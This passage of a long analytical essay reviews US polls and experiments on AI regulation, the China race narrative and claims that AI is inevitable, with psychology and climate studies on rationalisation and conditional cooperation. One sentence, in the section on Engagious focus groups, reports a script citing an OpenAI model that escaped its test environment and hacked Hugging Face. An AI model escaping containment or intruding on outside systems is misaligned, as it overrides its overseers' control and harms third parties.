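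That is the most useful result here on the race narrative, because voters heard the warning about China and still wanted the rules. But because of the word "potentially", some voters may have chosen stricter rules without believing that America would lose its lead. Those voters would be rejecting the race narrative rather than accepting it and choosing safety anyway.

An earlier AI Policy Institute poll, from June 2024, described the careful option more attractively. According to TIME, 75 per cent of voters in each party preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The poll described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter who was mainly afraid of China had a good reason to choose it.

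The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that want protection from AI companies, paid for a poll with a similar result. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that more respondents supported guardrails than believed America must lead China in technology. Many respondents may have held both views.

The table below uses the pollsters' wording as closely as their published accounts allow.

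| Poll and who was behind it | Sample and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, a non-partisan research centre | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | Is AI technology in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| CBS News with YouGov | 2,051 adults, 16–18 September 2026 | Should AI development slow down or stop, and must the US develop AI faster than China? | Most say slow down but don't stop, and most say faster than China |
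| Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research centre | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June 2026 | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| Change Research, a polling firm, reported by Swartz | 2,702 registered voters, 3–7 April 2026 | Stricter rules for AI, even if that means potentially ceding the lead to China? | Majority for stricter rules |
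| Fox News | 1,001 registered voters, 12–15 December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| RAND, a research organisation | 2,000 Americans, spring 2025 | How important is it for the US to be the world leader in AI development and use, from 0 to 10? | 72% give 6 or more, 37% give 10 |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, reported by Semafor | Americans, published September 2025 | Are you confident that the US will have the most advanced AI in a decade? | 15% confident |
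| AI Policy Institute, an advocate of caution, reported by TIME | 1,040 Americans, late June 2024 | A careful controlled approach, or moving as fast as possible to be first? | 75% of each party careful |

All of these polls predate Trump's rejection of global regulation at the APEC summit in November 2026.

### How wording moves the numbers

The AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll is useful for studying wording because it put similar proposals to the same voters in several forms. One proposal was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 per cent, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 per cent. Advocates and opponents of a pause could therefore both quote the poll accurately in support of their position.

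Support for banning local data centres also depended on the alternative. 57 per cent wanted a ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent wanted the identically worded ban when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety requirements. Many people who appear to want AI stopped will accept regulation instead.

Daniel Colson, the institute's director, told TIME in 2024 that stopping AI development "is not seen as an option". That could mean the public thinks stopping is impossible, or only that people prefer something milder. The later poll supports the second reading. Nearly two-thirds chose a ban when the only alternative was no regulation, and it would be odd for them to choose a ban they thought was impossible.

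Questions that ask people to agree or disagree with a single statement usually produce higher figures than questions that offer a choice, partly because some respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. In the institute's poll, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. That proposal is similar to the temporary ban, which only 21 per cent chose over standards. The proposals differ because AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans, but much of the difference between 82 and 21 must come from offering people another way to express concern.

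The Future of Life Institute's poll has a smaller example. Respondents rated several approaches to AI one at a time. Among those who work in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least a few of them must have supported both.

Industry groups also write questions that help their case. TechNet, which represents technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. Its *National Tracking Poll* (2025) found 69 per cent concerned that other countries were moving faster on AI, "potentially threatening America's long-term global security". Voters could agree that such a threat would be concerning without much belief in a race, and their answers don't show whether they would give up safety rules to win one.

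The advocates' polls are still useful because the AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both published detailed results, and because AP-NORC and Pew, which have no stake in a pause, also find widespread unease and only moderate enthusiasm for competing with China. The larger weakness of the AI Policy Institute's poll is its sample, which came from online panels that anyone can choose to join. The exact percentages are less reliable than the changes in answers from one question wording to another.

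### Do people think anything can be done?

Pollsters repeatedly measure support for AI regulation, but they rarely measure whether people believe it would work. None of the results above comes from asking people directly whether AI development can be slowed, or whether a pause or a law would make AI safer if governments adopted it. A handful of poll questions come close to this.

The closest question comes from a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults, which YouGov also conducted, in May 2026. Two-thirds said US government policy would not "make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways", including 20 per cent who said it "certainly will not". These answers are about what the government *will* do rather than what it could do, so they don't necessarily show resignation. Eighty per cent of Democrats were pessimistic, compared with 47 per cent of Republicans, which suggests that many respondents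 were judging the Trump administration.

Some of the pessimism extends beyond Trump. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI. This shows distrust of politicians, but not doubt that governments are able to control AI.

The most relevant poll on whether rivals would hold back is an older one by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group. It found that 74 per cent of Americans, and 66 per cent of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit AI development. The poll directly measures the belief that the race narrative mainly affects, and the result is bad news for anyone proposing a treaty that relies on trust. It is weaker evidence about a treaty with inspections, which are meant to make agreements possible between countries that don't trust each other.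 To measure belief in that kind of treaty, a pollster would have to describe the inspections and then ask whether China could get away with cheating.

Swartz reports that a Change Research poll in March 2025 found voters divided on whether current policies were effective at preserving America's lead and slowing China. Pollsters can therefore ask whether people think a policy works separately from whether they support it, but they have not done so for a pause.

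There is some indirect evidence that people think regulation would help. Nearly two-thirds of respondents to a survey by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The survey covered 1,330 adults in February and March (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). People who thought regulation was useless would have little reason to want more of it. But some respondents may have meant that the government had neglected its duty, whether or not regulation would succeed, so this is a weak measure of belief that regulation would work.

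Commentators sometimes treat polls on other questions as if they measured belief in inevitability. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* says that the public sees AI's expansion as "all but inevitable", citing an Ipsos poll in which 63 per cent expected to use AI tools more in the future. But people who expect to use AI more may still think that governments could stop companies from building superintelligence. Trust in companies is also a poor measure of belief in inevitability, because low trust can be a reason to demand regulation. Gallup (2026) found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses a lot or some to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025.

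California Insider came closer by asking its readers whether AI development was advancing faster than our ability to control it, and 88 per cent agreed. Its readers aren't representative of the general public, and the wording encourages agreement. Readers could also agree either because they think control is impossible or because they think legislators should act faster.

Individual respondents sometimes describe beliefs that the percentages miss. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told the Associated Press after AP-NORC's poll, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." He added that AI was "going to evolve". His remarks express low self-efficacy and something like the inevitability narrative. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, also thought that AI "progresses fast on its own" once it gets going, but its speed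 didn't bother her. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the race narrative, objecting to the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Three people can't show how common any of these views is, but their answers do show that people who believe AI moves by itself can differ in whether that belief troubles them or makes them feel powerless.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports what might be resignation on a large scale. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27 per cent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. The share who thought extinction likely and did not rank AI that high was 25 per cent of all voters. So more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely put at least two other issues ahead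 of AI.

Some of them may have decided that nothing can be done, as the extended parallel process model predicts for people who are frightened and feel powerless. Others may have been thinking of extinction centuries away, given an answer they don't take seriously, or had more immediate worries, such as paying the rent. The headline's explanation is that they don't care, but answers to the two questions can't show whether they are indifferent or in despair.

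## Do messages about the race change what people want done about AI?

In the only known experiment to test a message about racing China on AI, an article urging the United States to stay ahead barely changed opinion. The 2018 experiment chose at random who received the article, then compared the groups. Polls alone can't show whether such messages change minds, because people who worry about China may have disliked AI rules all along. In a 2024 survey, support for fast development rose sharply after questions about China, but the survey had no comparison group. No known experiment has randomly assigned a message that AI is inevitable.

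### Three articles about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran the 2018 experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* as part of a longer survey on AI. According to GovAI's *Appendix A*, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 2,387 Americans and narrowed them down to 2,000 who resembled the adult population in gender, age, race and education. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

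All respondents first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter read nothing more. The others also read one of three short articles, reprinted in GovAI's *Appendix B*.

- *The nationalist article* reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI, stay ahead of China and work with American companies on military systems. It quoted a leaked memo in which a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
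- *The war-risk article* reported that some prominent thinkers feared both countries would rush out military AI they did not fully understand, with accidents that might involve nuclear weapons. It quoted Elon Musk, who called national competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- *The common-humanity article* repeated the same warning word for word but replaced Musk with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation but that researchers could also create it "for the good of the world".

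Respondents then rated two statements on a scale from strongly disagree (−2) to strongly agree (+2). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

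| What people read after the opening statement | Respondents | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 510 | 49.4% | 13.8% | 48.5% | 15.7% |
| Nationalist article | 505 | 47.8% | 17.0% | 45.9% | 18.5% |
| War-risk article | 493 | 46.1% | 19.8% | 50.3% | 15.7% |
| Common-humanity article | 492 | 49.7% | 12.9% | 51.2% | 15.2% |

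The nationalist article is the closest of the three to what Johnson and Andreessen say, but it didn't increase support for military investment. Its readers were slightly less supportive of both military investment and cooperation than the comparison group. With about 500 people in each group, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

The comparison group had also just read that an arms race was beginning, so this result doesn't show that the race narrative has no effect. The experiment tested how an argument for winning the race affects people who have already heard about it. The nationalist article might have looked more effective if the comparison group had read nothing about a race. The two statements also leave out the policies that matter most here. Neither mentions a pause or rules for American companies, although the common safety standards in the second come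 close to mutual restraint.

It is also an old result. ChatGPT was four years away, and the articles concerned weapons, not superintelligence.

### What the 27 per cent measures

The war-risk article reduced the share of people who agreed with military investment by only about three percentage points, which GovAI reports as a 27 per cent decrease in agreement.

The 27 per cent appears to be the relative fall in the average score. GovAI's analysis gave people who answered "don't know" the average score of the whole sample. Scored this way, the published answers average about 0.614 for the comparison group and 0.446 for readers of the war-risk article. The gap of 0.168 is 27 per cent of 0.614.

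A percentage change in such a score doesn't mean much, because it depends on how the researchers numbered the answers. If they had used a scale from 1 to 5 instead of −2 to +2, the same answers would have produced a fall from 3.614 to 3.446, which is less than 5 per cent. The shift was roughly 0.15 standard deviations, which is small. Most of it came from a rise of six percentage points in outright disagreement.

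Even this small effect is somewhat doubtful. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. Another reason for doubt is that the common-humanity article contained the same warning about accidents but had no such effect. Perhaps Musk's quotation made the difference, because he blamed competition between countries, while Hawking spoke about AI in general and offered some hope.

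If the effect is real, talking about the race can make people less eager to join it. Andreessen says that mentioning China to politicians has the opposite effect, but he presents China as the danger, whereas Musk warned about the competition.

### Wanting to compete and cooperate

The experiment also found almost no linear relationship between people's support for military investment and their support for cooperation. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that the two answers always moved in opposite directions. If people treated competition and cooperation as alternatives, those who wanted military investment would tend to reject cooperation, and the correlation would be strongly negative.

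GovAI concludes that many respondents did not think the policies were mutually exclusive. That is reasonable, since a person may want strong American military AI as protection in case talks fail, or think that China will only negotiate with an equal. But the correlation could also be near zero if some respondents did see the policies as conflicting. The habit of agreeing with whatever a pollster reads out raises the correlation, and could offset the effect of those respondents' answers.

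One published figure fits badly with this result. GovAI writes that 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation also favoured more military investment. About 48 per cent of the whole sample favoured investment, so if the two answers were unrelated, the share among cooperators should have been about the same. A figure of 29 per cent would suggest a real conflict between the two aims. The correlation is probably more reliable, since GovAI's *Appendix C* gives it separately for each group and it is always weak. It was −0.03 among readers of the nationalist article and −0.12 among readers of the war-risk article, who were therefore slightly more inclined to see a choice between the two aims.

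So people who accept that America must compete with China may still want an agreement with it. Campaigners for a treaty may not have to talk them out of the race narrative first.

### Asking the same question twice

America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports a bigger shift. The polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Newt Gingrich's company Gingrich360 surveyed 2,000 registered voters online for the project from 11 to 14 May 2024, asking whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible" or policies that limit its development. At first, 19 per cent chose speed and 66 per cent chose limits.

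The pollsters then told voters that if the United States slowed down, China and its ruling Communist Party could take the lead in AI. Asked which was the greater risk to the safety of the American people, 43 per cent chose a Chinese lead and 36 per cent chose rapid American development. The pollsters then asked whether voters trusted the Communist Party to comply with international limits on AI, and repeated their original question. This time 33 per cent chose speed and 50 per cent chose limits.

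The increase is 14 percentage points, or about 74 per cent of the original 19, although America's New Majority Project calls it "a 14% increase". It is also only the net change, although the full report claims that 14 per cent of Americans changed their opinion. If some voters moved from speed to limits, more than 14 per cent must have moved the other way.

| Group | Preferred speed at first | Preferred speed after the China questions | Change in points | Saw Chinese leadership as the greater risk |
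|---|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 19% | 33% | +14 | 43% |
| Republicans | 19% | 35% | +16 | 47% |
| Democrats | 24% | 36% | +12 | 37% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% | 30% | +16 | 49% |
| Generation X | 16% | 36% | +20 | 44% |
| Millennials | 25% | 33% | +8 | 41% |
| Generation Z | 34% | 35% | +1 | 23% |

The youngest voters were by far the least worried about Chinese leadership, and their support for speed hardly changed, as one would expect if the thought of China caused the shift in other age groups. But they also started with the highest support for speed, and the other groups ended up close to them, so there may be another explanation.

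The main problem is that nobody knows how voters would have answered the second time without the China questions. Some might have changed their minds just from thinking about AI for a few more minutes. Others could probably guess what the pollsters wanted when the same question came back beginning with "Now". The bias could also run the other way, since people like to appear consistent and may stick to their first answer even when a message has given them doubts.

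Random assignment would have avoided most of this at no extra cost. The pollsters could have asked a random 1,000 of the voters about AI policy before the China questions and the other 1,000 after them. Each voter would have answered the policy question once, and any difference between the groups beyond chance would have been due to the China questions.

Still, a 14-point shift within a few minutes is large, and I would be surprised if all of it came from the design.

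The sponsor also concedes that fast development remained a minority position. Although 43 per cent of voters thought Chinese leadership in AI was the greater risk, only 33 per cent wanted the fastest possible development, so at least a tenth of voters held the first view without the second. In April 2026, when Swartz and his colleagues asked voters directly about the trade-off, a majority chose stricter rules even if that might mean losing the lead.

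### How the China objection comes up in conversation

The most recent message tests are small and qualitative. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups the firm held on four days in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which lines they like.

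The six measures advocated in the main script included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents, a "kill switch" and stronger export controls on chips. Some of the conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same, which is the race narrative's objection to unilateral restraint. These men still thought something could be done, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

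Engagious doesn't report testing any reply to the objection, so the groups don't show what would answer it. People can also support an agreement without expecting China to keep to it. The men may have meant that they would accept limits on American companies only if China accepted them too.

Some liberals instead doubted that companies would follow the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Her question is about response efficacy, so a campaign that persuaded her that Beijing would cooperate would not address her main worry.

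Making catastrophic risk believable to conservatives was the harder task. In July the script relied on warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which convinced liberals more than conservatives. In August Engagious replaced them with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious says this had a "sizable persuasive effect". But participants had already supported the six measures in July, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

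These findings come with no scores or participant numbers, and the firm was developing a message in favour of safety rules. The firm also tested an opposing script, but the arguments it describes from that script are about health, food, education and economic growth. The groups therefore can't show how persuasive the safety message remains when an opponent brings up China.

### Messages about jobs, danger and the environment

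Experiments with other messages about AI give some idea of how much a short text can change people's views. The largest, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents, chosen at random, read a statement by a fictitious politician about the economic effects of AI and automation. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised policies to promote the technology. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

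The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene and whether respondents would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which were also optimistic, pessimistic and balanced. Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted intervention and 45 per cent would sign a petition.

| Statement | Change in share wanting intervention | Change in share willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
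| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

What people want can therefore change separately from what they are willing to do. Readers of the balanced statement wanted more intervention but were less willing to sign petitions. The drop was mainly for the optimistic petition, which lost 3.4 points. People who become less sure that AI is good for workers have an obvious reason not to sign a petition promoting it, so the drop need not reflect resignation.

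The pessimistic statement is more relevant to fatalism because it made more people want politicians to act without making more people willing to sign a petition. Some readers may have thought a petition was pointless, while others may have thought it was unnecessary because the politician in the statement had just promised to protect workers. Battiston and colleagues did not ask participants for their reasons. Only about 3 per cent of the sample signed on the website, so stated willingness to sign is a poor guide to action.

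The effects on policy preferences also faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again around two months later, they found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention. Donald Trump was elected and the German government collapsed in between, which may have hidden a small effect. Respondents also read only one statement, so this result doesn't rule out a lasting effect from hearing the race narrative repeatedly.

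An earlier experiment used language closer to that of runaway technology. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested messages about AI on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020. One group read a "Pandora's box" message, which said that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A second group read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, a third read both messages, and a fourth read neither.

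Support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, averaged 2.41 after the Pandora's box message, 2.59 after the hopeful one and 2.50 after neither. The difference in support between the two messages, 0.17 standard deviations, was significant, but support after either message did not differ significantly from support after no message. Pictures affected support only in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, when the Pandora's box message appeared with images of villainous AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, and highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful message appeared with images of Alexa and Siri.

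Participants who saw the Pandora's box message read that AI was dangerous, not that nobody could stop it, so the message doesn't test the inevitability narrative despite its name. One of the three items measuring support was about banning AI altogether, but the researchers averaged it with the other two and didn't ask whether a ban would work.

A more recent experiment shows that a message can weaken support for regulation without suggesting that regulation is futile. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative US sample of 2,142 people positive or negative messages about AI's environmental effects. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects and less supportive of regulation, presumably because they saw less need for it.

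The meaning of "AI" also varies between these studies. Zhang and Dafoe's articles were about weapons, Battiston and colleagues combined AI with industrial robots, and Bingaman and colleagues described computers that think for themselves. An effect on opinions about military robots may not carry over to a treaty on superintelligence. The FrameWorks Institute had found in earlier research that the public poorly understood what AI is and how it works, so it ran a pilot survey to find a usable definition before starting its own experiments on AI messages (*Framing the Social Implications of AI*, 2026).

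### Nobody measured whether people thought restraint would work

None of the experiments described here reports response efficacy (the belief that an action would work) as an outcome, or tests whether losing that belief explains lower support for limits. It therefore remains a hypothesis that these narratives work by making restraint look futile. Leach illustrates it with a remark by Michael Rothschild, a defender of the inevitability of capitalism, who said that being for or against a natural phenomenon is "a waste of time and mental energy". People who came to see AI that way would be expected to lose interest in laws to slow it, but nobody has shown that voters reason like this after hearing that AI is inevitable.

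The 2024 survey shows why the missing measurement matters. Voters first considered that slowing down could put China in the lead, which suggests that restraint is harmful. They then considered whether the Chinese Communist Party would comply with an agreement, which suggests that a treaty might fail. Support for limits fell by 16 points after both questions. Some voters may have decided that limits were dangerous, others that limits were useless, and others that beating China mattered more to them than they had realised. Showing voters a treaty with reliable inspections might win back those who found limits useless, but it might not win back those who cared most about beating China.

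Zhang and Dafoe came closest to measuring the belief that AI's risks can be governed. Directly after the arms-race experiment, their questionnaire lists questions about how likely it was that the United States and China could cooperate on particular AI problems. On average, respondents put the chance at 48 per cent for making AI systems safe and aligned with human values, and at 40 per cent for preventing AI surveillance from violating privacy. GovAI reports these answers for the whole sample, not separately for the readers of each article. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the nationalist article made cooperation seem less likely. Even so, people can believe that two countries could cooperate without believing that their agreement would make AI safe.

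## What have experiments on other issues found about "inevitable" and "others will do it anyway"?

Experiments about elections, tuition fees and driving laws suggest that people can view an unwelcome outcome more favorably when it seems certain, but that a small doubt may turn them against it. In climate surveys, most people want their own country to act whatever other countries do. But in one American experiment, telling people that the United States couldn't solve the problem alone lowered their support for acting alone by 12 points.

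### Coming to like what seems certain

Anticipatory rationalisation means changing how much one likes an outcome to fit how likely it seems. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, described two forms. In "sweet lemon" rationalisation, an unwelcome outcome looks better as it becomes more likely. In "sour grapes" rationalisation, a welcome outcome looks worse as it becomes less likely.

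In the week before the November 2000 US presidential election, the researchers surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall in Palo Alto and Stanford University. Each person read one of five forecasts, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1 per cent. The forecasts ranged from a 51–43 victory for Al Gore, through a tie, to a 51–43 victory for George W. Bush. People then rated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's presidency would be.

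Republicans liked Bush less when he seemed likely to lose and liked Gore more when he seemed likely to win. Democrats also liked Gore less as his chances fell, but the increase in their liking for Bush as his chances rose was only marginally significant. People without a party preference did not change their ratings of either man.

The forecasts also indicated how many other voters supported each candidate, so some people may have favoured a candidate because others did. To rule this out, Kay and colleagues ran a second study in which 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees put the chance of a change in tuition fees at 20, 50 or 80 per cent. The change was a rise or a cut, and was either very large or small. The more likely a large change was, the more desirable students rated it, whether it was a rise or a cut. For small changes, likelihood made no difference to the ratings.

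The students always preferred a cut in fees, but they disliked a large rise less if they thought it was likely.

Stating a probability also changed beliefs less than one might expect. Another 183 students read the same messages and rated how likely the change in fees was, on a scale from 1 to 9. Their average ratings were 4.26, 4.63 and 6.00 for stated chances of 20, 50 and 80 per cent. Whatever figure they read, students found a rise in fees much more believable than a cut. People who hear that superintelligence is certain will likewise judge the claim partly by what they already believe about technology companies and governments.

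For a pause on AI, sour grapes may matter more than sweet lemons. A person who wants a pause but keeps hearing that it has no chance could come to want it less, while still believing that it would work if governments adopted it. Support would then fall in polls without any loss of response efficacy.

### How a small doubt can revive resistance

Other research has found that people often value a freedom more when somebody tries to take it away, a reaction psychologists call reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that this reaction depends on whether the restriction is certain.

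In their first study, 76 undergraduates all read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would.

Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower speed limits more favorably than the group that read only the experts' view. Students who thought it was merely likely viewed them less favorably than that group, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Both effects came from frequent drivers, and neither message made a noticeable difference among people who seldom drove.

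The second study, of 258 US residents, was about banning phone use while driving. Some participants read that a ban would definitely take effect, others read that there was a small or a reasonable chance that officials would vote it down, and the rest read nothing about a ban. The text was about the United States for half of the participants and about India for the other half.

Americans who read that their country was certain to ban using a phone while driving said that being able to do so mattered less to them. Those who read that the ban might fail said it mattered more, and a small chance of failure had about the same effect as a reasonable one. When the ban was in India, its certainty made no significant difference. This helps rule out the explanation that people assumed a law must be sensible if it was certain to pass, since they could have assumed the same about a law in India.

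In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin said that if she can't do anything about a restriction, "I'm better off if I just give up", but if she has a chance of beating it, she has a reason to fight. This resembles the idea that people resign themselves when they feel powerless. However, the experiments measured how much people liked the restriction or the freedom, not whether they thought resistance would succeed or whether they resisted.

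The 2002 and 2012 results also conflict. If the 2012 explanation is right, students should have resisted a large tuition rise with an 80 per cent chance of happening, because it wasn't certain. But they disliked it less than a rise with a 20 per cent chance. Perhaps a fee increase doesn't feel like a loss of freedom. Or perhaps all the students resented the possible rise, but less so when it was likely. Every group in the 2002 study read about the likelihood of the rise, so the study can't show whether that happened. The 2012 study doesn't support this second explanation, because people reacted similarly to very likely and somewhat likely bans.

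### Do the results hold up?

The groups in the 2012 studies were small, about 25 people each in the speed-limit study and 32 in the phone study, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Laurin and colleagues did find the same pattern with two different laws, as Kay's earlier team had with an election and tuition fees. But Kay worked on both papers, and agreement between separate research teams would be more convincing.

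*Response to restrictive policies* (Laurin, Kay and colleagues, 2013), a follow-up, suggests that attention matters as well as certainty. It found that people reacted favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare. So a politician who mentions inevitability in passing might meet less resistance than one who spells out what listeners are about to lose.

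Laurin later tested the idea outside the laboratory in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). Her three field studies, one of them preregistered, covered a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a targeted smoking ban in Ontario and the presidency of Donald Trump. According to the abstract, which Bownds (2018) reproduces on his blog, people rationalised each of these more in the days just after it began than in the days just before.

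People presumably already expected all three events, since bans have starting dates and Trump had won the election, so their approval rose even though the outcome had hardly become more certain. Laurin says in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* that people adjust their perceptions more once something has happened than when they only anticipate it. Comparing the days before and after an event can't fully separate this effect from other causes, such as news coverage of an inauguration or people finding a ban less of a nuisance than they expected.

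The size of the effect also varies by issue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade*, while legalising same-sex marriage shifted attitudes less.

### What this predicts for claims about AI

No one can set a date for superintelligence the way a city can for a ban on plastic bottles, so the claim that it is inevitable is a forecast. Speakers who make this claim often have a financial interest in AI, and most listeners can find a reason to doubt it. If the 2012 results apply to AI, people who dislike the prospect of superintelligence may oppose it more strongly after hearing that it is *almost* certain. Only those who came to believe it was completely unavoidable would become more accepting of it.

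Going from 95 to 100 per cent certain could then matter more than going from 50 to 95. Opponents of superintelligence would only need to show that they have some chance of winning. The 2002 results are less encouraging for them, because acceptance increased with likelihood, so a small doubt would presumably make only a small difference.

Both papers found effects mainly among people with a stake in the outcome. Few voters rank AI among their top issues, so many Americans may resemble the students who seldom drove, and a claim of inevitability may affect them little. People who already care about AI would be the most likely to change their minds in either direction, including those who might otherwise campaign for a pause.

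The same psychology could help regulation, because a pause also restricts companies and people who want better AI products. Users might resent a limit less if they knew it would take effect than if Congress were still debating it, and Laurin's field studies suggest that approval would rise again once the law was in force.

Laurin and colleagues suggest that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent for people to rationalise, such as the American government announcing that the state would arrange all marriages from now on. Human extinction is worse, and it is hard to imagine anyone warming to it. A person who thinks superintelligence is certain would therefore more probably come to believe that it is safe, or that its benefits justify the danger.

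People can also keep opposing an outcome they expect, as many respondents to the Future of Life Institute's poll did with expert-level AI.

### The climate catalogue

Climate policy is the best-studied case of the claim that restraint is pointless because others won't join in. In 2020 William Lamb and co-authors catalogued twelve "discourses of climate delay", arguments by people who accept climate change but justify doing little about it. They sorted these into four groups: shifting responsibility to others, favouring solutions that change little, stressing the downsides of action, and surrendering to climate change. Four of the twelve closely resemble claims about AI.

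| Argument in the catalogue | Climate version | Similar claim about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whataboutism | Our emissions are trivial compared with another country's | Other countries will build it, so our rules make no difference |
| The "free rider" excuse | If we cut emissions, others will take advantage of us | If we slow down, China will take the lead |
| Change is impossible | Deep cuts go against human nature or our way of life | No government will ever agree to stop |
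| Doomism | It is too late to prevent a catastrophe | The genie is out of the bottle |

The catalogue classifies arguments but does not measure whether they persuade anyone. The arguments it lists are not necessarily false, since free riding (benefiting from other people's sacrifices without making one's own) is a real problem.

Suppose there are five countries, and cutting emissions costs a country 10 but brings each of the five a benefit of 3 (the numbers are invented). A country that cuts alone pays 10 and gets 3. If all five cut, each pays 10 and gets 15. But a country does even better if only the other four cut, because it gets 12 and pays nothing. A self-interested government will therefore be reluctant to cut without some assurance that others will too. The example doesn't show whether ordinary citizens reason this way.

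### Do citizens make climate action conditional?

Most people say that their support for action on climate change does not depend on what other countries do. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) analysed a 2009 survey that asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether their side should make every possible effort against climate change, however little others did, or only match other countries' efforts. On average, 79 per cent chose every possible effort. The share was 76 per cent in the United States and ranged from 61 per cent in Turkey to 92 per cent in Portugal.

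In a World Bank poll in 16 countries, mostly developing ones, an average of 86 per cent of people thought their country should act on climate change with or without a global agreement, while 8 per cent wanted it to act only if others did. In China, 96 per cent favoured acting either way. People who expected climate action to raise energy prices were at least as likely to favour this as people who did not, so it is less likely that they supported action only because they thought it would be free.

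Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 American adults, recruited online, what the United States should do in five situations, in which most other countries increased their use of fossil fuels by a large or small amount, kept it the same, or reduced it by a small or large amount. Answers ran from −100 for a large American increase to +100 for a large American cut.

Higher answers meant more American restraint. The average was 53 when other countries polluted the same amount as before, 64 when they made small cuts, and above 70 when they made large ones. It did not fall when they polluted more.

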